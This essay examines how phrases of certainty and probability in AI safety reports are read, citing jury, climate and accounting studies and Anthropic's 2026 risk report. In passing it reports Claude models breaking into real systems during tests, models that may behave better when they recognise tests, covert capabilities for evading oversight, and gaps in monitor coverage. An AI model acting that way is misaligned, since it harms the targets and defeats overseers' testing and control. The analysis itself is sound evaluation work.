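Legal scholars often equate proof beyond a reasonable doubt with 90% certainty. They base this on the jurist William Blackstone's principle that acquitting ten guilty people is better than convicting one innocent person. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt, p, is greater than 10 × (1 − p), which means p must be above 10/11, or about 91%.

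The same reasoning gives a much stricter standard for dangerous AI systems. If releasing an unsafe system would be 1,000 times as bad as holding back a safe one (an invented ratio), an official should approve a system only when the chance that it is safe enough is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. If she gives "firmly convinced" its courtroom meaning of about 90%, she should conclude that the developer is far less certain than she needs. But she may wrongly assume that a phrase strong enough to convict someone of a crime is also strong enough for her decision.

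Jurors do not agree that "beyond reasonable doubt" means 90%. In *On measuring quantitative interpretations of reasonable doubt*, Dhami (2008) measured people's standards by asking them directly, inferring a threshold from decision theory, and plotting how well each probability fitted the phrase (a membership function). The three methods gave different, uncorrelated results for the same people but predicted verdicts equally well, so no one should treat a figure from any one method as the true meaning of the standard. Dhami and colleagues also report that a single person may accept anything from around 50% to over 90% as an interpretation of the phrase.

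For their own experiment, they recruited 200 employees of a large pharmaceutical company in the UK. They tested definitions that mention action, which several US states use, and did not test "firmly convinced". Participants imagined sitting on a jury but received no details of a case. One group of 50 read a definition based on proof strong enough for a reasonable person to be "willing to act" on it in the most important matters of their own life. On average, this group said they would need 89% proof to find someone guilty (standard deviation 8 points). The group's membership functions were much less precise, since the percentage that fitted best averaged 95% but the lowest that fitted at all averaged 41%.

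Another group of 50 read about doubt that would make a reasonable person "hesitate to act". Their average answer was 40%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Dhami and colleagues interpret this as a far lower standard of proof. But they asked this group how much doubt, rather than how much proof, would make them hesitate to find someone guilty. If participants took the question literally, 40% doubt would correspond to about 60% certainty of guilt, which is still well below 89% but closer to it than 40% is. Under either reading, participants in this group also disagreed with one another far more.

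Expert witnesses in American courts have often given opinions "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty". In 2016 the National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the US Department of Justice, recommended that they stop, because scientists do not normally use the phrase and it could mislead jurors. It sounds like the result of a measurement, but a witness can say it without having measured anything. A safety team that wrote "we have a high degree of scientific confidence" could mislead readers in the same way.

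### "I am 90% sure" and "there is a 90% chance"

Being sure of something differs from giving its chance, even when both are expressed as a number. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, point out that it sounds natural to be "75% sure" that the Amazon is longer than the Nile, but odd to say there is a 75% chance of it, because the lengths are already settled and the speaker only lacks knowledge. "A 75% chance" sounds better for coin flips, where the outcome is random. They found that *New York Times* writers tended to follow this pattern in two years of articles.

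Listeners also infer from a speaker's wording how the speaker reached a judgment. When a speaker was "sure" of something, participants inferred that the speaker had thought about that particular case and felt they knew the answer. When the speaker mentioned a "chance", participants were more likely to infer that the speaker had relied on how often such things happen.

AI safety involves uncertainty about existing facts and uncertainty about chance events. A model either has hidden goals or it doesn't, so "we are 90% sure that it has none" suits that question. Whether a criminal uses the model in an attack next year depends partly on chance. If a developer writes "there is a 10% chance that the model has hidden goals", an executive might wrongly assume that the developer has records of many similar models and found hidden goals in a tenth of them. "We are 90% sure" is less likely to give that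 impression.

Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, separated the effect of "I" from the effect of words such as "sure" and "chance". They asked 192 people to rate eight sentences about an 80% likelihood of rain the next day on a scale from 1 (the speaker's own opinion) to 4 (objective facts, computation or consensus).

| Term used with "80%" | Personal ("I am", "I think" or "I'd say") | Impersonal ("It is" or "There is") |
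|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Sure | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Probability | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Chance | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Removing the speaker from the sentence made it seem about one point more objective on a four-point scale. Changing "certain" or "sure" to "probability" or "chance" had little overall effect on this rating. It made people more likely to think the speaker had reasoned from past frequencies, but only by 0.13 points on another four-point scale. Participants may have exaggerated the differences because they rated all eight sentences and could easily compare them, whereas an executive normally sees only one version.

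An editor who changes "we are 80% certain" to "it is 80% certain" may make a safety claim look more objective without adding evidence. The edit can also change the claim's meaning. In a study by Løhre and Teigen (2016), *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain*, people gave higher figures for their own certainty than for impersonal certainty about the same event. For example, someone might say "I am 70% certain" but "it is 60% certain" that a team will win.

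Løhre and Teigen also found that people considered impersonal estimates of a task's duration more reliable than personal ones. But according to Fox and Ülkümen's summary of the results, personal wording revealed more about the speaker's views and made the speaker seem more accountable.

### Do people believe a confident adviser?

People tend to treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of competence, which psychologists call the "confidence heuristic". In *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, Teigen and Juanchich (2024) describe the evidence for it as consistent and cite a recent replication. This gives a developer a reason to sound sure, but writing "we are certain" is not necessarily the best way to do so.

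Teigen and Juanchich ran nine studies with 2,784 participants, comparing claims of certainty with plain statements. In one scenario, two men estimate the distances to nearby towns. Alfred just gives a distance, while Bruno adds "I am certain". In two studies, 58% of participants thought Alfred was more confident. Teigen and Juanchich suggest that people rarely stress their certainty about something nobody disputes, so mentioning it hints at a dispute. Mentioning certainty also reminds listeners that they are hearing a judgement.

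Impersonal claims of certainty were more likely to increase trust than personal ones. In a scenario about two climate scientists predicting sea-level rise, 212 of 323 participants trusted a prediction worded "it is certain" more than a plain one. In a new group that saw "I am certain" instead, only 124 of 299 preferred it to the plain prediction.

In the last study, 481 people read forecasts from a climate scientist, each in one of three wordings. One forecast was that Australia would be at least 1.5 degrees warmer by 2050. Participants put the probability at 69% on average when the scientist stated this plainly, 65% after "I am certain" and 74% after "it is certain". These differences are small compared with the spread of individual answers, which had standard deviations of 25 points or more.

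Personal certainty does not always weaken an expert's claim. Teigen and Juanchich cite an earlier paper, *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"* (Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota, 2017), as finding that listeners gave more weight to experts who used personal wording. People who write safety reports are experts, but they also have a stake in the decision, and none of these experiments tested that combination. On this evidence, "we are firmly convinced" could make an official either more or less inclined to believe the claim than the plain statement "the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" would.

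Claims of certainty can also change how people read a figure. When a speaker said it was certain that an aircraft could fly 1,500 miles without refuelling, 32% of participants took this to mean at least 1,500 miles, compared with 16% when the speaker simply stated the distance. If a developer writes "we are certain that the safeguards block 95% of attacks", some readers may take 95% as a guaranteed minimum when the developer meant it as an estimate.

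Løhre (2020) reports in a conference poster that leaders can seem less competent when they admit to being uncertain themselves than when they describe the situation as uncertain. A safety team worried about its reputation might therefore prefer "the science is uncertain" to "we don't know". But "we don't know" would often be more useful to an executive, because it suggests that more testing might help. Participants in Løhre's research still accepted both kinds of uncertainty as reasons to postpone a decision and gather more information, and they said they preferred honest reports to a show of confidence.

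### When the confident adviser is wrong

Some participants in the pub scenario learned that both men's estimates were wrong by 10 miles, then rated each from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely right). In the first study, Bruno's "I am certain" received a rating of 2.5 and Alfred's plain statement 2.6, so claiming certainty did not make the error seem any worse. In another version, Bruno made the same error but said he was "not certain". His rating rose to 5.3, while Alfred's was 2.3. The results of the second study were similar.

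These participants judged how correct an estimate was, not whether they would trust the speaker again, and the mistake harmed nobody. If the same leniency applies to safety reports, a developer that admits its doubts would have some protection after an accident. But it would gain that protection only if the error is discovered, whereas any benefit from sounding confident comes as soon as the official decides. Many safety claims are never clearly tested. There may be no attack, for reasons unrelated to the safeguards, and the developer's confidence will then look justified.

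### Accountability without a number

Statements of conviction are defensible. They show that a conclusion is a judgement and whose it is, so an executive can question those people and later remember whether they were right. They also avoid false precision. A team that cannot agree on a probability may still honestly agree that it is convinced, and Anthropic said it published no figure for sabotage risk because there was no consensus.

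However, "we" is a weak form of accountability because it can refer to the report's writer, the whole safety team or the whole company, and it hides disagreement among them. In the employee survey behind one of Anthropic's "very low" ratings, five of the sixteen people questioned had at first given a less reassuring answer. If a named evaluator signed the judgement, readers would have a much clearer idea of whom to ask about it.

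A more serious objection is that nobody can check "firmly convinced" against outcomes. A claim of 90% confidence can be checked this way, though it takes a series of outcomes rather than a single failure. If a developer is 90% confident in each of 20 independent claims, about two should turn out false. If eight do, the developer was almost certainly overconfident, since the chance of eight or more failures would be only about 1 in 2,400 if its confidence were justified. A developer that had said it was "firmly convinced" of all 20 could still defend its wording, because it never specified how often such claims should turn out true.

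The legal profession may prefer such wording for a similar reason. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) suggests that people explain reasonable doubt with vague phrases such as "firmly convinced" partly because a figure such as 90% could make them more accountable and expose errors of judgement. This weakens the argument that statements of conviction make writers accountable, because readers may know whom to blame but be unable to show that the writers claimed too much.

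A robbery case shows how stating confidence as a number can help. The only evidence against a young defendant was an eyewitness who rated their certainty as "seven or eight", apparently out of ten. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned the guilty finding by two votes to one, according to Judicature's *Legal standards by the numbers*. The majority relied partly on a 1971 study in which judges put proof beyond a reasonable doubt above 70 to 80%. If the witness had said only "I'm convinced", the court would have had no figure to compare with that standard.

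An executive can likewise ask a safety team how sure it is, out of 100. The answer may be badly calibrated, but she can compare it with the certainty she needs and with the team's later record. If the team can't give even a rough range, she can ask what test result would change its mind. A team that would change its mind if outside testers broke the safeguards within a week has made a claim that someone can check. If the team can't think of any such result, she has good reason to give its conviction little weight.

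## Can a reader tell a low risk from a poorly supported claim?

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", though it apparently still thought its arguments supported "very low". The rating covers the danger that a model with access to an organisation's systems deliberately tampers with them in a way that leads to catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of Anthropic's 186-page report on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, calls the change a "precautionary bump" that Anthropic did not think its formal reasoning required. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, also describes the claims as supporting "very low" and attributes the higher rating to "increased uncertainty". Someone who saw only the two ratings would naturally conclude that the models had become more dangerous.

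An official who saw the new rating might think that the danger had grown and ask for tighter safeguards. Or she might think that Anthropic's estimate was much the same but rested on weaker evidence, and ask for more investigation. Axios encouraged the first interpretation with a headline about "AI risks rising", and reported that Anthropic had cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

The most important incident came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its normal safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models in late July. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet without being told to, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic had not read the transcripts when it published its report. The incident was therefore evidence about how the model behaves and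 a reason to doubt the report's argument, which was written largely without it.

Such doubt raises the overall probability of harm. In the earlier example, the chance of a severe attack was 1 in 10,000 if the developer's argument was right and 1 in 100 if it was wrong. A reviewer who is 99% confident in the argument should put the overall chance at about 2 in 10,000. If an incident cuts her confidence to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 11 in 10,000, although the developer's figure has not changed. Anthropic could therefore say, without contradicting itself, that its arguments pointed to a "very low" risk and that the overall risk was "low". But a risk of 11 in 10,000 supported by a fully convincing argument would also be called "low".

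### What the August rating rested on

Anthropic based the rating on eight claims of different kinds. Some grade likelihood, such as "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where "pervasive" means that the fault would show up across a wide range of situations. Others grade harm, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", or judge Anthropic's own analysis, such as "Threat modeling is sufficient".

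thezvi agreed with the new rating, and would have chosen "low" even after accepting every claim, because the whole analysis could be mistaken. The post also points out that one of the claims, "Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low", already prevents a lower rating. If the total risk includes this one, the total can't be smaller. Either the overall rating could never have been "very low", or Anthropic does not use "low" as a fixed grade.

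Some of thezvi's other objections are about how well the claims are supported. Anthropic considers harm from undetected pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and thezvi replies that a developer is unlikely to have mitigated something it failed to detect. Someone who reads only the word "low" cannot tell that Anthropic's claim is disputed.

One argument against changing the rating is that if a developer raises a grade as a precaution when its risk estimate hasn't changed, readers can no longer use the grades to track risk from one report to the next. "Very low, but with less confidence than in February" would have been more informative. ai.rud.is found the labels the least interesting part of the document and valued its descriptions of incidents more, because they contain specific claims that could turn out to be false.

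Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic did separate the level of risk from its confidence in the assessment. It wrote of its assessment of an unreleased model that "we are less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", in a passage quoted by Axios. The reason was that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. An official who reads this learns that the evidence got worse, and why. For misalignment, Anthropic changed the risk grade because of the same kind of doubt.

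Another revision concerned a past risk. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had downgraded its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons after finding that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, so it already existed when Anthropic published the February verdict. Both verdicts describe the same situation in February, but the second was worse because Anthropic had since learned of the gap in a safeguard it was relying on then.

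Outside reviewers can help readers judge the evidence, but the amount of evidence they see also varies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers who rely on a company's own report can check whether its argument supports the risk rating, but they can do little to check the underlying facts. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of a summary that mentioned only the agreement would not learn that the models may have crossed this threshold.

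### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors two scales. The likelihood scale describes how probable an outcome is, using phrases tied to percentages. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how well a finding is supported. Authors choose a confidence level by grading the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. A large body of conflicting evidence may justify no more confidence than a few studies that agree. The panel tells authors not to treat confidence levels as probabilities.

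The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report on the physical science used both a likelihood scale and a confidence scale in one finding about how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The "very likely" range was from 2°C, with high confidence, to 5°C, with medium confidence. Readers could see that the lower end was better established than the upper end, which a single confidence rating for the whole range would have hidden.

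A reader who does not know the system can still confuse the scales, because "low confidence" sounds like "low probability". If a safety team reported "low confidence that the model could attack a power grid", an executive might feel reassured. But in the panel's sense, the statement would mean that the team hardly knew whether the model could do it.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, a 2015 directive on analytic standards, lets American intelligence analysts say how likely an event is and how confident they are in that judgement, but not in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule. A hurried reader may remember "high" and "attack", or blend likelihood and confidence into one impression of certainty. The panel, by contrast, puts both in one sentence, usually with the confidence level in brackets.

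Under the American rule, Anthropic's August conclusion might have read: "A catastrophe of this kind is very unlikely. We have moderate confidence in that judgement because we have not yet read the transcripts of a serious incident." This wording is invented, but an official reading it would have known to ask about the transcripts.

Separate scales help only if readers keep likelihood and confidence apart, and the experiments give mixed results. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked scientists who had written for the climate panel to interpret its language. Even these scientists let the confidence level affect how they read likelihood phrases, giving wider probability intervals for a phrase when it came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence". That is a sensible reaction to weaker evidence,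 but the panel defines each likelihood phrase by a fixed interval, so their answers agreed only partly with the official guidance.

National security professionals did better in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018), which divided confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information might change the estimate. Each affected the professionals' evaluations of high-stakes decisions differently. In another experiment, people with little experience of judging uncertainty could also tell the three apart when making political forecasts. The professionals resemble the officials who read safety reports more closely than patients or students do, but they received the information separately, whereas an official who reads the word "low" must first realise that it might contain two judgements.

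Ordinary language makes it harder to tell a low risk from a poorly supported claim, because a phrase such as "70% certain" could describe either the chance of the event or how sure the speaker is.

### Why a case is weaker than its parts

A developer could be very confident in each part of a safety case and much less confident in the whole. Barrett and colleagues illustrated this in their 2025 paper with a fragment of the cyber misuse case that has seven parts. If the conclusion needs all seven to hold, and they hold or fail independently of one another, the confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each part:

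overall confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

To be 95% confident overall, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, since 0.9927 to the seventh power is 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, overall confidence is only 70%. An executive who read seven statements, each marked 95%, would probably feel about 95% sure overall.

Barrett and colleagues doubt the assumptions that the parts are independent and that the conclusion needs all of them. In a real case, one mistake can undermine several parts at once. For instance, if the testers failed to draw out a model's full hacking ability, their results would be too reassuring about both simple and complicated attacks.

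Independence between the parts matters less than one might expect when a developer wants a guarantee. In the worst case, the doubts never overlap, so seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. A developer with about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts can therefore claim 95% overall, however the parts are related. In the best case, all the doubts come from one shared cause, and 95% confidence in each part is enough. Multiplying the confidence levels as if the parts were independent can therefore be too pessimistic when they are related, but it is hardly ever too optimistic when the doubts are this small.

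The assumption that every part is needed matters more. Suppose two independent tests each give 90% confidence that a model cannot carry out an attack, and either would be enough alone. The chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the developer can be 99% confident. If the conclusion needed both tests to be right, the figure would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A reader who sees only the confidence in each part can't work out the confidence in the conclusion without knowing how the parts fit together.

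In the August report, Anthropic supports its conclusion that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four mutually supporting claims, each weaker than the conclusion. Two are that such misalignment is "unlikely", one is that it is "somewhat unlikely", and the last is that it is "somewhat unlikely" that the training produced it. The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four claims draw on different evidence. Suppose someone starts at 50%, and each line of evidence on its own would lower her estimate to 20%, dividing the odds by four. Four independent lines would divide the odds by 256 and leave a chance of about 0.4%.

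The gain is smaller if the four lines share a weakness, which they may well do. Anthropic also claims that "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight without leaving signs. thezvi reports that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Readers on average take "unlikely" to mean about 18%, so an official who relied on ordinary usage would infer a nearly one in five chance that much of the argument fails. This is different from the chance of a catastrophe, because a model able to hide its actions might have no harmful ones to hide. But a chance that high is hard to reconcile with high confidence in the case, and Anthropic presumably meant a lower one.

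### "No evidence of" and "cannot rule out"

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has caused a serious incident nobody has noticed. The developer searches its records and reports "no evidence of" any such incident. The developer could truthfully report this whether the search was likely or unlikely to find one. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such an incident, her estimate should fall to (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2%. If it had only a 10% chance, her estimate should fall only to about 18%.

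On 30 July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pressed the company on whether it could now affirm that these were the only cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident, from January.

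Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude examined more closely. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check, but four successes out of four are weak evidence about how often the search succeeds. A method that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

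Sometimes the records that would show a problem don't exist. ai.rud.is explains that the setting that turned off the bioweapon filters for contractors also stopped the system from logging what the filters would have caught. During those eleven months, anyone who checked the log could have reported "no evidence of misuse by contractors" without having learned anything. Anthropic later ran a new check on the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate testing, the check flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no concerning misuse in them. A report could have used much the same wording before and after this check, but with far better evidence afterwards.

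Sampling raises a similar problem. According to the same account, the company's monitor examined only 0.2% of the category of traffic in which all the cyber incidents behind the new misalignment rating happened. If the monitor picks exchanges at random, an incident would have to span about 350 exchanges for the monitor to have an even chance of examining any of them, and it could still fail to recognise the incident.

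If nobody has tested a system, both "there is no evidence of danger" and "we cannot rule out danger" are true. The first means that the developer has not shown the system to be dangerous, and the second means that it has not shown the system to be safe. An editor can therefore make a summary comforting or alarming by choosing between them.

Developers often use "cannot rule out" to explain a decision. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. This reasoning requires the developer to show that the model is safe, and an executive can apply that requirement without knowing how probable the danger is. But if she has to weigh the danger against something else, such as a year's delay, she needs to know roughly how probable it is and why the developer can't rule it out.

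The climate panel's use of the phrase in its 2021 report is more informative. The panel writes that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 cannot be ruled out if emissions are very high. It adds that it has low confidence in this projection because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave. Readers learn the size of the harm, the conditions under which it might happen and the gap in knowledge. The panel doesn't give a probability because it did not have one it trusted.

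### Three hundred runs without a failure

Developers often have a record of successful tests, and statistics can show how much such a record rules out. Suppose a safeguard fails in a fraction p of all runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a record would happen only 5% of the time:

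(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three". Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised it among doctors in a 1983 article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

If a safeguard goes 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If it really failed an average of once in every 100 runs, about 5% of test series this long would still show no failures. The true rate may be far below 1%, or even zero, but the tests alone don't establish that. The 95% describes the method, which gives a limit at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The tests don't show a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that probability would also depend on what the developer had reason to believe before testing.

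| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible at 95% confidence | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The last column matters because a popular system may handle millions of requests. A safeguard that "did not fail once in 300 attempts" could still fail thousands of times after release, though an executive who hears that phrase may think it is practically perfect. Most of those failures might be harmless, and other safeguards might catch the rest. But a developer relying on clean runs alone would need three million of them to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

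Even the 1% limit is too low if the runs are not independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 attacks, each tried ten times, and the safeguard always responds to the same attack in the same way. The developer then has only 30 independent results, and the limit is about 10%.

The test runs also have to represent the conditions in which people will use the system. This is a serious problem if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only 30 of the 300 runs then show how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, so the limit for those situations is again about 10%. If it recognises every test, a perfect record puts no limit on its failure rate after release, however many such tests it passes.

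Anthropic's August assessment lists "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among its limitations. It argues that a model's awareness of being tested only partially undermines the tests. thezvi thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. Such a model has the most reason to behave well when it suspects a test, so a clean record would be least informative about the models the tests are meant to catch.

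Models may behave better when they think they are in a test, but they may also take actions they would avoid if they thought the situation was real. In the four incidents that Anthropic described, its partner had built the tests as simulations and told Claude that it had no internet access. A mistake in the set-up connected Claude to the real internet, and it broke into real systems. A developer therefore needs evidence of how behaviour in tests relates to behaviour in use, and running the tests more times can't replace that evidence.

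### Belief and plausibility

A brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, describes another way to separate probability from support, which is to give two figures. The figures come from a theory of evidence that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. "Belief" is the share of the evidence that supports a claim. "Plausibility" is 100% minus the share that supports the opposite. The gap between them is the share of the evidence that favours neither side.

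The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is one in six, or 17%. If you have never seen the die and someone may have loaded it, you might still guess 17%, because you have no reason to favour any number. But you would have almost no evidence for that figure. Now suppose you are 90% sure that the die is fair and know nothing about how it behaves if it isn't. Your evidence gives 15% support to rolling a six (0.9 × 1/6) and 75% to not rolling one (0.9 × 5/6). The remaining 10% supports neither. Your belief in a six is therefore 15%, and its plausibility is 25%, which is 100% minus the 75% support for not rolling one.

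| What you know about the die | Belief in a six | Plausibility of a six |
|---|---|---|
| It is certainly fair | 17% | 17% |
| It is 90% likely to be fair | 15% | 25% |
| It is 50% likely to be fair | 8% | 58% |
| Nothing | 0% | 100% |

A developer could report the risk of a serious attack in the same way. Suppose one company gives a belief of 1% and a plausibility of 2%, and another gives 1% and 30%. Both might call the risk "low". An official who will not accept a risk above 5% could approve the first company's system but would have to ask the second for more evidence. If further tests narrowed the second company's range to 1% to 3%, she could approve that system too and would know the change came from better evidence.

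The method requires someone to decide how much of the evidence supports each side, and experts may disagree about that as much as they do about a single probability. Combining evidence from several sources can also go wrong. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion, while each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule gives a belief of 100% in a tumour, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor rules out.

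The names of Dempster and Shafer's measures could also mislead readers. People who call something "plausible" usually mean it is fairly believable, as METR presumably did when it wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. In Dempster and Shafer's theory, a claim can have a plausibility of 100% simply because nobody has any evidence against it. An executive who saw "plausibility of catastrophe: 30%" might well take 30% to be the developer's estimate of the risk. "Between 1% and 30%, depending on questions we have not yet answered" would be harder to misread.

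## How do executives and officials read these phrases, and what reaches them?

No published experiment appears to have tested AI regulators or executives of AI companies on the phrases in safety reports. Most participants in the experiments so far were students, patients or members of the public, whereas the people who approve AI systems read cautious professional prose as part of their job. The closest groups studied are accountants, finance directors and climate negotiators, who must also act on other people's statements of uncertainty.

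### Accountants and finance directors

Accounting rules rely on probability phrases. A company facing a lawsuit generally has to record a liability if it will "probably" have to pay, and need not mention the lawsuit if the chance of paying is "remote". AASB and KASB's *Accounting Judgments on Terms of Likelihood in IFRS* (2015), a preliminary paper by staff of the Australian and Korean standard setters, counts at least 32 terms of likelihood in the international accounting standards.

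Doupnik and Richter, in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, asked American and German-speaking accountants to put percentages on terms from those standards. The Americans took both "probable" and "likely" to mean about 71% on average, much as the public does. They were more consistent than the public about opposites, as their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 98%, compared with about 85% in other studies. That puts their average for "unlikely" at about 27%, well above the 18% that laypeople gave in health studies. An accountant on a company's board who reads that an attack is "unlikely" may therefore think the chance is more than one in four.

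Despite their training, the accountants disagreed about low probabilities. The standard deviation of the Americans' answers averaged 14 percentage points for phrases that meant more than 50% and 21 for phrases that meant less. Safety reports state their main conclusions in phrases for low probabilities, which these readers disagreed about most. "Remote" averaged 16% in this study, while Doupnik and Richter cite averages of 9% and 12% from two earlier studies of auditors.

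Sixty-two of the German-speaking accountants read the terms in English. Their averages differed significantly from the Americans' for nine of the 16 terms. They gave lower numbers for seven of these and higher ones for "assurance" and "remote". Those who rated their English as good or excellent answered much like the rest, so poor English does not explain the gap. Doupnik and Richter also compared accountants who knew the international standards well with those who did not. The two groups differed on only three terms among those who read in English, and on none among those who read in German. Working with the standards had apparently done little to change what people thought the words meant.

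Translation also changes how people read these phrases. The German version of the standards translates "no longer probable" in three ways, and Doupnik and Richter found that only one of them matched the American reading of the English. AASB and KASB report that the Korean version uses one expression for both "virtually certain" and "reasonably certain". An official who reads a safety report in translation could therefore miss a distinction that its writers intended.

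The Australian and Korean staff also found that accountants did not clearly distinguish "unlikely" from "highly unlikely". Members of the public do, on average, distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely", so the finding may be specific to accountants or to the survey. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic used several claims that something was "unlikely" to support a conclusion that something was "very unlikely". A reader who treats the two phrases as the same would miss that the conclusion was meant to be stronger than the individual claims.

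The accountants interpreted "probably" more conservatively for liabilities than for assets, and many said they allowed for their own level of caution when applying the standards. The staff paper also cites a 1997 study by Laswad and Mak, which found no consensus even among New Zealand's standard setters on what the terms meant.

Evidence on company executives is scarce. *Interpretation of probability expressions by financial directors and auditors of UK companies* (Simon, 2002) surveyed auditors and the finance directors of large listed companies about 30 phrases. Many phrases had similar meanings and conveyed them well, but several conveyed their meaning poorly. According to Doupnik and Richter, Reimers (1992) compared auditors with engineering managers, marketing managers and graduate students, and found that people treated many of 30 phrases as synonyms. If an AI company's executives do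 the same, they may recognize only two or three levels of confidence when a safety team uses six phrases to express six levels.

### What "reasonable assurance" promises

An auditor who approves a company's accounts gives "reasonable assurance" that they contain no material misstatement. International auditing standards define this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The comparison is useful for AI safety because the auditor is an outside expert telling non-experts how far to rely on a company's claims about itself.

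The American accountants agreed more closely on "reasonable assurance" than on any other term, with a standard deviation of just under 10 points. The phrase may be less clear elsewhere. *A Study of Uncertainty Expressions in Australian Accounting and Auditing Standards* (Patel, Warnakulasuriya and Psaros, 2003) found that Australian auditors varied a good deal in how they interpreted a set of terms that included it. German-speaking accountants gave the word "assurance" by itself a higher probability than any other English term, and a much higher one than the Americans did.

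Investors often want more assurance than auditors offer. In a survey of American investors that Epstein and Geiger published in 1994, 47% wanted audits to give absolute assurance against material errors, and more than 70% wanted it for fraud. Epstein and Geiger asked what investors wanted from an audit, not what they thought "reasonable assurance" meant. But someone who wants a guarantee may well take the word "assurance" to mean one. An official who wants to know that a model is safe could likewise mistake a reviewer's statement that it "agrees" with the developer's conclusion for a guarantee.

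### Climate negotiators and the limits of expertise

In 2017 Bosetti and colleagues published an experiment with policymakers and negotiators at the Paris climate conference. Participants estimated how much the planet would warm by 2100, then saw a summary of climate models' forecasts and estimated again. The negotiators moved towards the forecasts, but gave them less weight than their own earlier beliefs. European business students who started with similar beliefs ended up closer to the forecasts.

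The negotiators also moved further when the summary showed the individual models' estimates along with the overall range, but this format made no difference to the students. A developer that tested a safety summary on students could therefore wrongly conclude that the format doesn't matter to officials and that they would largely accept its estimate.

The negotiators may have understood correctly but thought they had good reasons for their earlier beliefs, or trusted the models less.

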